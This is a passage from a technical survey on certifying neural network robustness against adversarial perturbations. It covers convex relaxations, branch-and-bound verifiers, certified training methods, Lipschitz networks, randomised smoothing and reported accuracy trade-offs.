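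The semidefinite relaxation certified an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, which had not been trained for certification, at an L_infinity radius of 0.1. Earlier relaxations had worked only at smaller radii, such as 0.05, on networks of this kind. But semidefinite programs take a lot of computation to solve, and the method has remained limited to fairly small networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

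Better slopes can improve a linear bound only up to a limit. If the constant in the example is changed from 0.75 to 0.4, the true minimum is 0.4, but the full linear program gives −0.1. No method that relaxes the two neurons separately can give a tighter bound, because the triangle is already the smallest convex set for each neuron.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much this limit matters in practice. They showed that a large family of linear verifiers all approximate one optimal relaxation, then solved that relaxation exactly for MNIST and CIFAR networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The exact solutions barely narrowed the gap between what the fast verifiers could prove and what PGD attacks could break. This held for both ordinary and robustly trained networks, so the remaining gap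 came mostly from the relaxation itself and not from shortcuts in solving it.

One way past the barrier is to relax a and b jointly, which can include the fact that a − b = 0. Semidefinite relaxations also link neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single neuron by relating its output to each of its inputs, not only to their weighted sum. A fast verifier built on this idea outperformed the best possible verifier limited to triangles. This tightening would not help in the example, because each neuron there has only one input.

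### Branch and bound

The most common way past the barrier is to divide the problem. In the example, splitting the range of x at zero makes the linear bound exact in each half. For x between 0 and 1, both units are active and a = b = x. For x between −1 and 0, both are inactive and a = b = 0. The bound rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in the original example and from −0.1 to 0.4 in the harder version, which is therefore certified.

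*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) sets out the general procedure, branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of regions and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a region from the list and split it.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each part, using a relaxation.
3. Compute an upper bound by evaluating the network at actual points, for which an attack works well.
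4. Discard every part whose lower bound is positive, and stop with a counterexample if any point has a negative margin.

Branch and bound certifies the input if no unresolved subproblems remain. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) show that earlier verifiers that had looked quite different are special cases of this method.

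A verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or the state of a neuron. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes splitting a neuron, which puts the points where a chosen ReLU's input is non-negative in one part and the rest in the other. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance network, which has five. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split neurons.

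Bounds that are faster to compute need more splits. In the original example, intervals still give a bound of −0.25 on the region from 0 to 1, because a and b both range from 0 to 1. Cutting the region in half raises the bound to 0.25, so intervals need three regions where the linear relaxation needs one. In the worst case, the number of regions still doubles with every unstable neuron. Modern verifiers bound many regions at once on graphics processors and use good bounds to discard most of them early.

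### From bounds to training losses

Certified training puts such a bound into the loss. For IBP, Gowal and colleagues take the lower bound on the right class's score and the upper bound on every other score. They minimise

κ · loss(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls gradually, to 1/2 in the experiments. Epsilon also starts at 0 and rises slowly to the target radius or a little beyond. The two losses are identical when epsilon is 0. At full radius, the intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the worst-case scores contain little information about the image. The slow increase lets the network learn to classify while its intervals are still narrow.

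The two-neuron example shows how a network can adapt to the bound. Suppose both neurons have an adjustable output weight v, so that f = v·a − v·b + 0.75. The true margin is 0.75 whatever v is, but the interval bound is 0.75 − v for positive v. Training lowers v, and once v falls below 0.75, IBP certifies the classifier. Lowering v does not harm this classifier, but in a real network the same pressure towards small weights restricts what the network can compute, which is one reason for its lower clean accuracy.

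Kaulen and colleagues describe three successors. One of them, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and one backward CROWN pass for the output, which gives tighter bounds than plain IBP and takes less computation than full CROWN. Training usually moves gradually from the CROWN-IBP bound to the plain IBP bound as epsilon increases.

SABR applies IBP to a smaller box inside the ball. It uses a PGD attack to find a point with a high loss, then propagates a box of radius τ · epsilon around that point, with τ below 1. In the two-neuron example with τ = 0.2, every such box gives a margin bound of at least 0.35, compared with −0.25 for the full interval.

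MTL-IBP computes two losses and adds them:

λ · (IBP loss on the full ball) + (1 − λ) · (loss at the point the attack finds).

At λ = 1 this is pure IBP, and at λ = 0 it is adversarial training.

### Sound certificates from unsound losses

Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP minimises a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. The three-unit network from the discussion of PGD shows how both can underestimate that loss. An attack that starts at x = 0 never finds the dip at x = 0.5. A SABR box of radius 0.2 around x = 0 also misses the dip and gives a margin of 1. For MTL-IBP, the attack loss of 0 and the relaxed bound of 60 give a training loss of 0.6 at λ = 0.01, though the true worst-case hinge loss is 3.

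These errors can't produce a false certificate, because the proof doesn't use the training loss. After training, a separate sound verifier checks the fixed network over the full ball. It would find no proof for the three-unit network, because none exists. A misleading training loss can, however, reduce the number of certified images. Gowal and colleagues separated the two stages in this way, training with IBP and measuring certified accuracy with an exact solver. They counted an image as not robust if neither the solver nor a fallback relaxation settled it in time.

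The unsound losses help because the full interval bound overestimates the worst-case loss, so training on it shrinks the weights more than robustness requires. Shrinking them less leaves a network that IBP alone may not be able to certify but branch and bound often can, which moves some of the work from training to verification. Konstantin Kaulen ran verification on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, using 10,000 test images for each network and allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 ran out of time, and those alone took almost 35 days of computing.

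### Why the loosest bound trains well

Researchers have repeatedly found that networks trained with IBP have more certified images than networks trained with tighter relaxations, even though a tighter bound should also give a better training loss. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), using each for both training and certification. The table shows their results for a convolutional network on MNIST at an L_infinity radius of 0.3. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation certifies on one ordinarily trained network over a range of radii. The hBox relaxation uses intervals only for unstable units.

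| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss continuous in the weights? | Sensitivity to the weights | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% |
| Fixed slope | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would never do worse with a strictly tighter relaxation. So when a tighter relaxation does worse in practice, the cause must be the search for good weights, and they point to two properties of the loss that make this search harder.

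One is continuity. Consider the output relu(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight that training adjusts. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP gives exactly that. CROWN also gives 1 as long as w is at most 0. Just above 0, CROWN switches its lower slope from 0 to 1, and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect the drop, so a small training step can move the weights into a much worse region.

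The other is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. With the fixed slope, the bound in this example is (1 + w²)/2, which has no jump but is curved where the true minimum is flat. The curvature compounds in deeper networks. Jovanović and colleagues express the bound as a ratio of two polynomials as the first layer's weights move along a line. For two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, their limit on the degree is 60,000 for the fixed slope and 1 for IBP. These limits are worst cases, but their plots show the same pattern of local peaks and valleys in which gradient descent gets stuck.

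The comparison of five relaxations can't isolate the cause, since only IBP has both good properties. A more controlled test by Jovanović and colleagues supports the role of continuity. They loosened IBP and added varying numbers of jumps while keeping the tightness roughly equal. At one level of looseness, certified robustness on MNIST fell from 78.3% with few jumps to 68.0% with many and 11.3% with the most, which is about the score of a classifier that always answers "1". They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the results beat IBP.

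Later work, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, has mostly kept IBP but reduced how strongly it constrains the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead keeps the tight relaxation and averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. This turns jumps in the loss into slopes that gradient descent can follow. If this can solve the optimisation problem, the paradox comes from current training methods rather than from tight bounds. However, Kaulen and colleagues found in 2026 that the best-performing methods compute their certified loss with IBP.

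### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers from different groups on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and combines branch and bound with linear bounds whose slopes are optimised. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with a proof or a counterexample. The table gives its results on six groups of problems.

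| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
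| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
| Networks trained with MTL-IBP | not stated | 60 | 6 minutes on average | 63.3% |

The first row shows how much verifiers have improved since Reluplex, which took days on some of the same problems and never finished others. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but their attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the tool settled only 61.5% of those problems even at the small radius of 1/255. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but in some of its 18 problems the attacker may change only a single pixel, which makes them easier than the network's size suggests.

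The percentages count problems settled by either a proof or a counterexample, so they are not certified accuracies. The organisers of several groups also removed images that a basic CROWN-style bound could already certify, and many of the MTL-IBP problems were chosen because they had previously taken a long time. A deliberately simple entrant, which runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, settled 46% of the main track. On the MTL-IBP networks it found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 11 counterexamples and 27 proofs. Every proof on those networks came from a tool that branches.

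The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it.

Among the other tools, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. This makes it hard to interpret the result of a tool named ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The problem set leaves out most images with known adversarial examples, so it would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

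## What do Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing guarantee?

Relaxations and branch and bound both bound a trained network's smallest margin around one image at a time, which takes much more computation as networks grow. Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing avoid that search. Lipschitz networks restrict the model so that a known constant limits how fast its scores can change anywhere. Randomised smoothing works with any network, but replaces the original classifier with a majority vote over its answers on noisy copies of the image. Both approaches replace the inner maximum in robust optimisation with a formula.

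### One constant for every input

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most by which its output can change per unit change of its input. Suppose the vector of class scores F(x) has constant L in the L_2 norm, so that for every x and δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖_2 ≤ L‖δ‖_2.

When the scores move, the top class's margin over a rival changes by the difference between those two scores' movements. For a total movement of a given length, the margin falls most if the top score drops, the rival's rises by the same amount and no other score moves. The fall is then √2 times the length. The smallest margin in an L_2 ball of radius epsilon is therefore at least m − √2·L·epsilon, where m is the margin at the centre, and the answer cannot change at any radius below

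m/(L√2).

With m = 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. The network computes m whenever it classifies an image, so if L is already known, the certificate takes a single forward pass.

The bound has the same form as m − epsilon‖w‖_* for a linear classifier and is used in training the same way. The worst hinge loss in the ball is at most max(0, 1 − m + √2·L·epsilon), so minimising this expression is certified training with a bound that takes very little compute. Brau and colleagues describe a variant called GloRo, which adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·epsilon. The network certifies an image exactly when the abstain class does not win, so ordinary cross-entropy training rewards certified answers.

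A network with L = 1 and tiny margins gives correct but useless certificates, and a large margin guarantees little if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two networks. The ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within an L_2 distance of about 0.07, while the Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24. Requiring L = 1 does not alone rule out any classifier, because dividing every score by L leaves the answers unchanged and shrinks the margins by the same factor.

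### Why orthogonal layers give a tight bound

Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound and takes little compute. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it stretches any vector. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.

For ordinary networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant, because multiplying them treats every layer as stretching most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and after a ReLU, the next layer might halve the first and double the second. Together they never increase a distance, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs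 in a row, the true constant is still 1 but the product is about a million, so the certified radius is about a million times too small.

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. All its singular values are 1, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product of the layers' constants. Adding ReLUs can make the network's true constant smaller than this product, because a ReLU shrinks some distances. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use other activations, such as sorting small groups of values or taking absolute values.

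Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal. The first adds a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I to the training loss, which makes W only approximately orthogonal. The second computes W from unconstrained parameters θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). Training must evaluate and differentiate this formula at every step. The third, manifold optimisation, updates W directly in steps that keep it orthogonal.

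The power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below. Stopping the method early therefore underestimates the Lipschitz constant L, which makes the certified radius too large. An estimate that approaches from above avoids this problem.

### How LipNeXt reaches a billion parameters

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses manifold optimisation to train Lipschitz networks with one and two billion parameters. An ordinary gradient step would make the weight matrix W non-orthogonal. The method keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the set of orthogonal matrices and turns it into a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. It then replaces W with W·exp(A), which is still orthogonal because the exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal.

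Computing a full matrix exponential at every training step would be too slow, so LipNeXt usually approximates it. Large networks train with small learning rates, which keeps A small, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are nearly exact. When the size of A is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2, and it computes the full exponential only when the size reaches 1. The small errors add up over many steps, so after each pass through the training data LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

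Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels. They usually do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead. In each block it moves one sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place, while orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Removing the shifts cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also reduced accuracy, possibly because information about position is then lost.

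LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Every part of the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. A pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors, and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters. BRONet relies on Fourier transforms, which need high-precision arithmetic, whereas LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format. Brau and colleagues point out that the 16-bit format has a drawback, because whether the constant really is 1 then depends on rounding throughout the training pipeline.

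LipNeXt has no attention layers, the central component of transformers. Attention multiplies its input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified using a Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

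### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and define a new one:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability of f(x + η) = c is highest.

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In practice, f labels many noisy copies of the image, and the most common label is the prediction. The certificate applies only to g, and f may be as fragile as any other network.

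Suppose there are two classes, and f labels noisy copies of a photograph x as "cat" with probability p. An attacker who adds δ to the photograph moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. To find how far the probability of "cat" can fall, Cohen and colleagues take the worst case over every classifier that labels noisy copies of x as "cat" with probability p. They therefore don't need to know anything else about f, such as its architecture or weights. This is still a robust optimisation problem, but the uncertain object is now the classifier.

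The worst classifier answers "cat" only on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Moving the noise by δ makes points further along δ more likely and points in the opposite direction less likely, so the cat share falls most if the classifier answers "cat" exactly where the probability drops most. The proof uses an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

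Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The flat boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x to give a cat share of p. The attack brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖_2, so the worst possible cat share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖_2/σ).

This stays above one half, and "cat" keeps winning, for every perturbation with L_2 norm below

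R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the cat share to 91% at worst, one of length 1 to 63%, and one of length 1.16 to 50%. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

No larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone, because f might be the classifier with the flat boundary. For linear classifiers, the formula gives the exact radius. The earlier example with weights (3, −4) and a margin of 3 had an L_2 radius of 0.6. With σ = 0.5, its vote share is Φ(1.2), or 88.5%, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

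Smoothing is also closely related to Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. Averaging over noise therefore provides a known Lipschitz bound, as the layers do in a Lipschitz network.

### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

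1. Label 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is valid with 99.9% probability.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

If the candidate wins 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.145, slightly less than the ideal 1.163. If it wins 99 votes out of 100, the bound is 0.911 and the radius is only 0.67.

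The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and unlucky noise could make the radius too large for about ten in 10,000 images. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses. However, an attacker cannot predict which radii will be too large if the program draws fresh noise after it receives the image.

A system that needs an answer but no certified radius can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and abstained on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. As with other certified systems, an attacker can cause abstentions on purpose, in this case by using a perturbation just inside the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie.

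Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose f classifies every possible image as "cat", so no perturbation can change the vote. After n unanimous votes, the 99.9% lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 votes. The largest radius the procedure can return is as follows.

| Unanimous votes | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
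| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

More noise raises this ceiling but makes the copies harder to label. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, the noise has an L_2 length of about 194, compared with certified radii of 1 or 2. A network trained only on clean images usually mislabels such noisy copies, so the base classifier needs training on noisy images, or a separate denoising network that cleans each copy first.

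The best noise level, σ, also differs from image to image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose it separately for each one. The usual proof requires the same σ for an image and its perturbed version, which a separate choice could violate. They prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, they use a second smoothed classifier that picks σ from a short list and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, their failure probabilities add up, and classifying an image takes about 60% more computation.

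### Why smoothing is weak for L_infinity

An L_2 certificate implies an L_infinity certificate with a much smaller radius. Changing each of d numbers by epsilon gives an L_2 norm of epsilon·√d, so the largest L_infinity ball inside an L_2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d. An ImageNet photograph usually has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, whose square root is about 388. An L_2 radius of 1 therefore implies an L_infinity radius of 0.0026, or 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. The same conversion applies to the L_2 certificates of Lipschitz networks.

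To cover the customary L_∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, randomised smoothing would have to certify an L_2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 votes it can certify at most 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and only if every vote agrees. σ would therefore have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that this does not work for L_infinity if the noise is independent and has the same symmetric distribution in every coordinate. The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the coordinates. As in the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues, random changes mostly cancel in the sum, while an attacker's add up. If the noise in each of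 the d coordinates has standard deviation σ, the sum has standard deviation σ√d, but adding epsilon to every coordinate raises the sum by epsilon·d. An epsilon of σ/√d is therefore enough to move the sum by a full standard deviation.

A certificate based on the vote alone must also hold for this classifier. If the top two classes have probabilities of 99% and 1%, Kumar and colleagues' bound limits the L_infinity radius to 7.1σ/√d for any noise of this kind. Gaussian noise gives 2.3σ/√d, so a better distribution could increase the radius by a factor of at most about three.

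*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion without assuming independence. Any noise that certifies a fixed L_infinity radius for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of coordinates. Dividing the Gaussian L_2 radius by √d is therefore almost the best that smoothing can do. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends this limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct vote, and suggests collecting more information about the base classifier to get around it.

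These theorems show how much noise is necessary, but not whether a classifier can still recognise the picture under that noise. Cohen and colleagues noted that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 56 × 56 thumbnail with a quarter of the noise, so σ = 1.6 becomes 0.4, which is still severe. If the thumbnail is still recognisable, higher resolution need not reduce the L_infinity radius, but it does not increase it either.

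### Cutting the cost of sampling

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Some of that work is unnecessary, because a clear vote needs fewer noisy copies than a close one. Voracek's 2024 method uses confidence bounds that stay valid whenever sampling stops, so the program can stop as soon as it has enough votes. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues measured Voracek's method at 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 seconds for standard sampling, with almost the same certified accuracy.

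Lin and colleagues go further and draw the votes without running the network on noisy copies. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, calculate how the noise would spread its scores, and draw votes from a simple distribution fitted to that result. This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image on a server. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, it reduced the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4.

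Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but their confidence bound covers only the fitted distribution. Their error analysis assumes that the noise barely changes the scores, and their results suggest that this assumption fails. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, real sampling confirmed a majority for the right class on only 8.4% of images, while the approximation reported one on 85.4%. These figures cannot both be correct for the same vote, so the reported radii are estimates and do not certify the smoothed classifier.

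Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explicitly accept a weaker guarantee in order to use fewer noisy copies per image. They first run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. They also run the network on one noisy copy of each and find a confidence threshold that rarely approves images the full certificate rejects. Each new image then needs 50 noisy copies to choose its label and one to check against the threshold, for a total of 51 instead of 2,000.

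The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future images are both approved and given a different label because of the perturbation. Individual images or rare classes can have a higher error rate. The method needs less computation than full smoothing but approves fewer images, 56% compared with 70% at an L_2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet. A system with more computation available can run the full certificate on every rejected image, which brings the average to 829 copies.

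Other changes to the vote can accidentally invalidate the certificate. Some systems, for example, discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows the problem with a single input number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies above 1 or below −1, and the classifier labels them by sign. At x = −0.1, "negative" wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the vote is tied at x = 0, only 0.1 away.

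The formula fails because the proportion of discarded copies changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues correct it by counting the discarded copies in the total. "Negative" then has 18.4% of all copies and "positive" has 13.6%, and the version of the formula that uses both classes' shares gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The correction needs no extra runs of the network.

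## How much clean accuracy do certified models give up?

Certified training, orthogonal layers and added noise tend to lower a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5% of test images correctly. Networks trained for certification at the customary L_infinity radius of 8/255 label about 54% correctly, and about 35% are both correctly classified and certified. Accuracy drops much less at smaller radii.

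The table gives some of the best published results. The L_infinity rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, the LipNeXt rows from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing rows from Sun and colleagues. Tiny ImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L_infinity | 0.3 | IBP | 98.5% | 94.0% |
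| CIFAR-10 | L_infinity | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L_infinity | 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L_infinity | 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | L_infinity | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L_2 | 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L_2 | 0.42 (108/255) | LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L_2 | 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
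| ImageNet | L_2 | 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L_2 | 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L_2 | 1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

For smoothing, the clean figure is certified accuracy at radius zero, so an abstention counts as an error.

### Pareto fronts instead of single scores

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. In MTL-IBP, for example, moving weight from the attack loss to the IBP loss makes the network easier to certify but lowers clean accuracy. Researchers used to report one setting per method, often without saying how they had chosen it. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original paper reported 80.1% clean and 63.2% certified accuracy, while CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, reported 78.8% and 64.4%. Neither result is better on both measures, and a comparison with another method could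 depend on which one is used.

Kaulen and colleagues compare whole sets of settings instead. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one. The Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting dominates. Their search found an MTL-IBP network with 79.9% clean and 64.5% certified accuracy. It dominates the CTBench result but not the original one, which has slightly higher clean accuracy.

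An automatic search ran three times for each method and benchmark, with 100 trials per run. Each trial trained a network with a new combination of settings, such as the learning rate, the training radius and the weights in the loss. The search used the results so far to predict which combination would extend the front most. It ignored networks with extreme trade-offs, such as those with clean accuracy below 60% or certified accuracy below 40% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. All the networks in the main comparison used the same convolutional architecture, CNN7.

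Running a complete verifier after every trial would have taken too long, so the search used fast bounds such as IBP and CROWN instead. Kaulen and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN on the networks on the front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image (300 seconds for MNIST). Where several networks had nearly the same accuracies, they verified only one. Cutting the 1,000-second limit to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

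The search improved on most published results, including those for older methods. CTBench had reported 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the search reached 76.3% and 60.9%. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of this gain to shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified one, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary. Some of the apparent progress of newer methods therefore came from comparing them with poorly tuned older ones.

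### Little progress at large radii

The newer methods are still clearly better at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, plain IBP reached 71.4% clean and 55.5% certified accuracy after tuning, while SABR reached 82.0% and 64.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was about nine points higher than IBP's.

At 8/255, the methods differ little in certified accuracy. Among the tuned CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen and colleagues list, the highest certified accuracy was 35.4% for IBP, 35.3% for MTL-IBP, 35.0% for SABR and 34.4% for CROWN-IBP. An IBP network from 2021 had already reached 35.0%. Clean accuracy improved more, from 48.9% for that network to about 54% for the best newer ones with similar certified accuracy. The methods also differ little on MNIST at radius 0.3, where they all reach between 93% and 94% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has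 reached its limit on that benchmark.

A better verifier would not help much at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for the four methods and attacked them. The networks still classified between 35.7% and 38.8% of test images correctly under attack, and CROWN alone certified between 32.3% and 34.5%. Even a perfect verifier could therefore add at most six points for any of these networks. The verifier matters more at 2/255. The retrained MTL-IBP network classified 68.8% of images correctly under attack, but CROWN certified only 50.1%. In the original paper, branch and bound certified 63.2% for a network trained with the same settings.

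### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in certified training commonly choose the network settings that score best on the test set. The test set should play no part in this choice, because it is meant to estimate accuracy on new images. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice problematic but followed it in their main experiments so they could compare their results with earlier ones.

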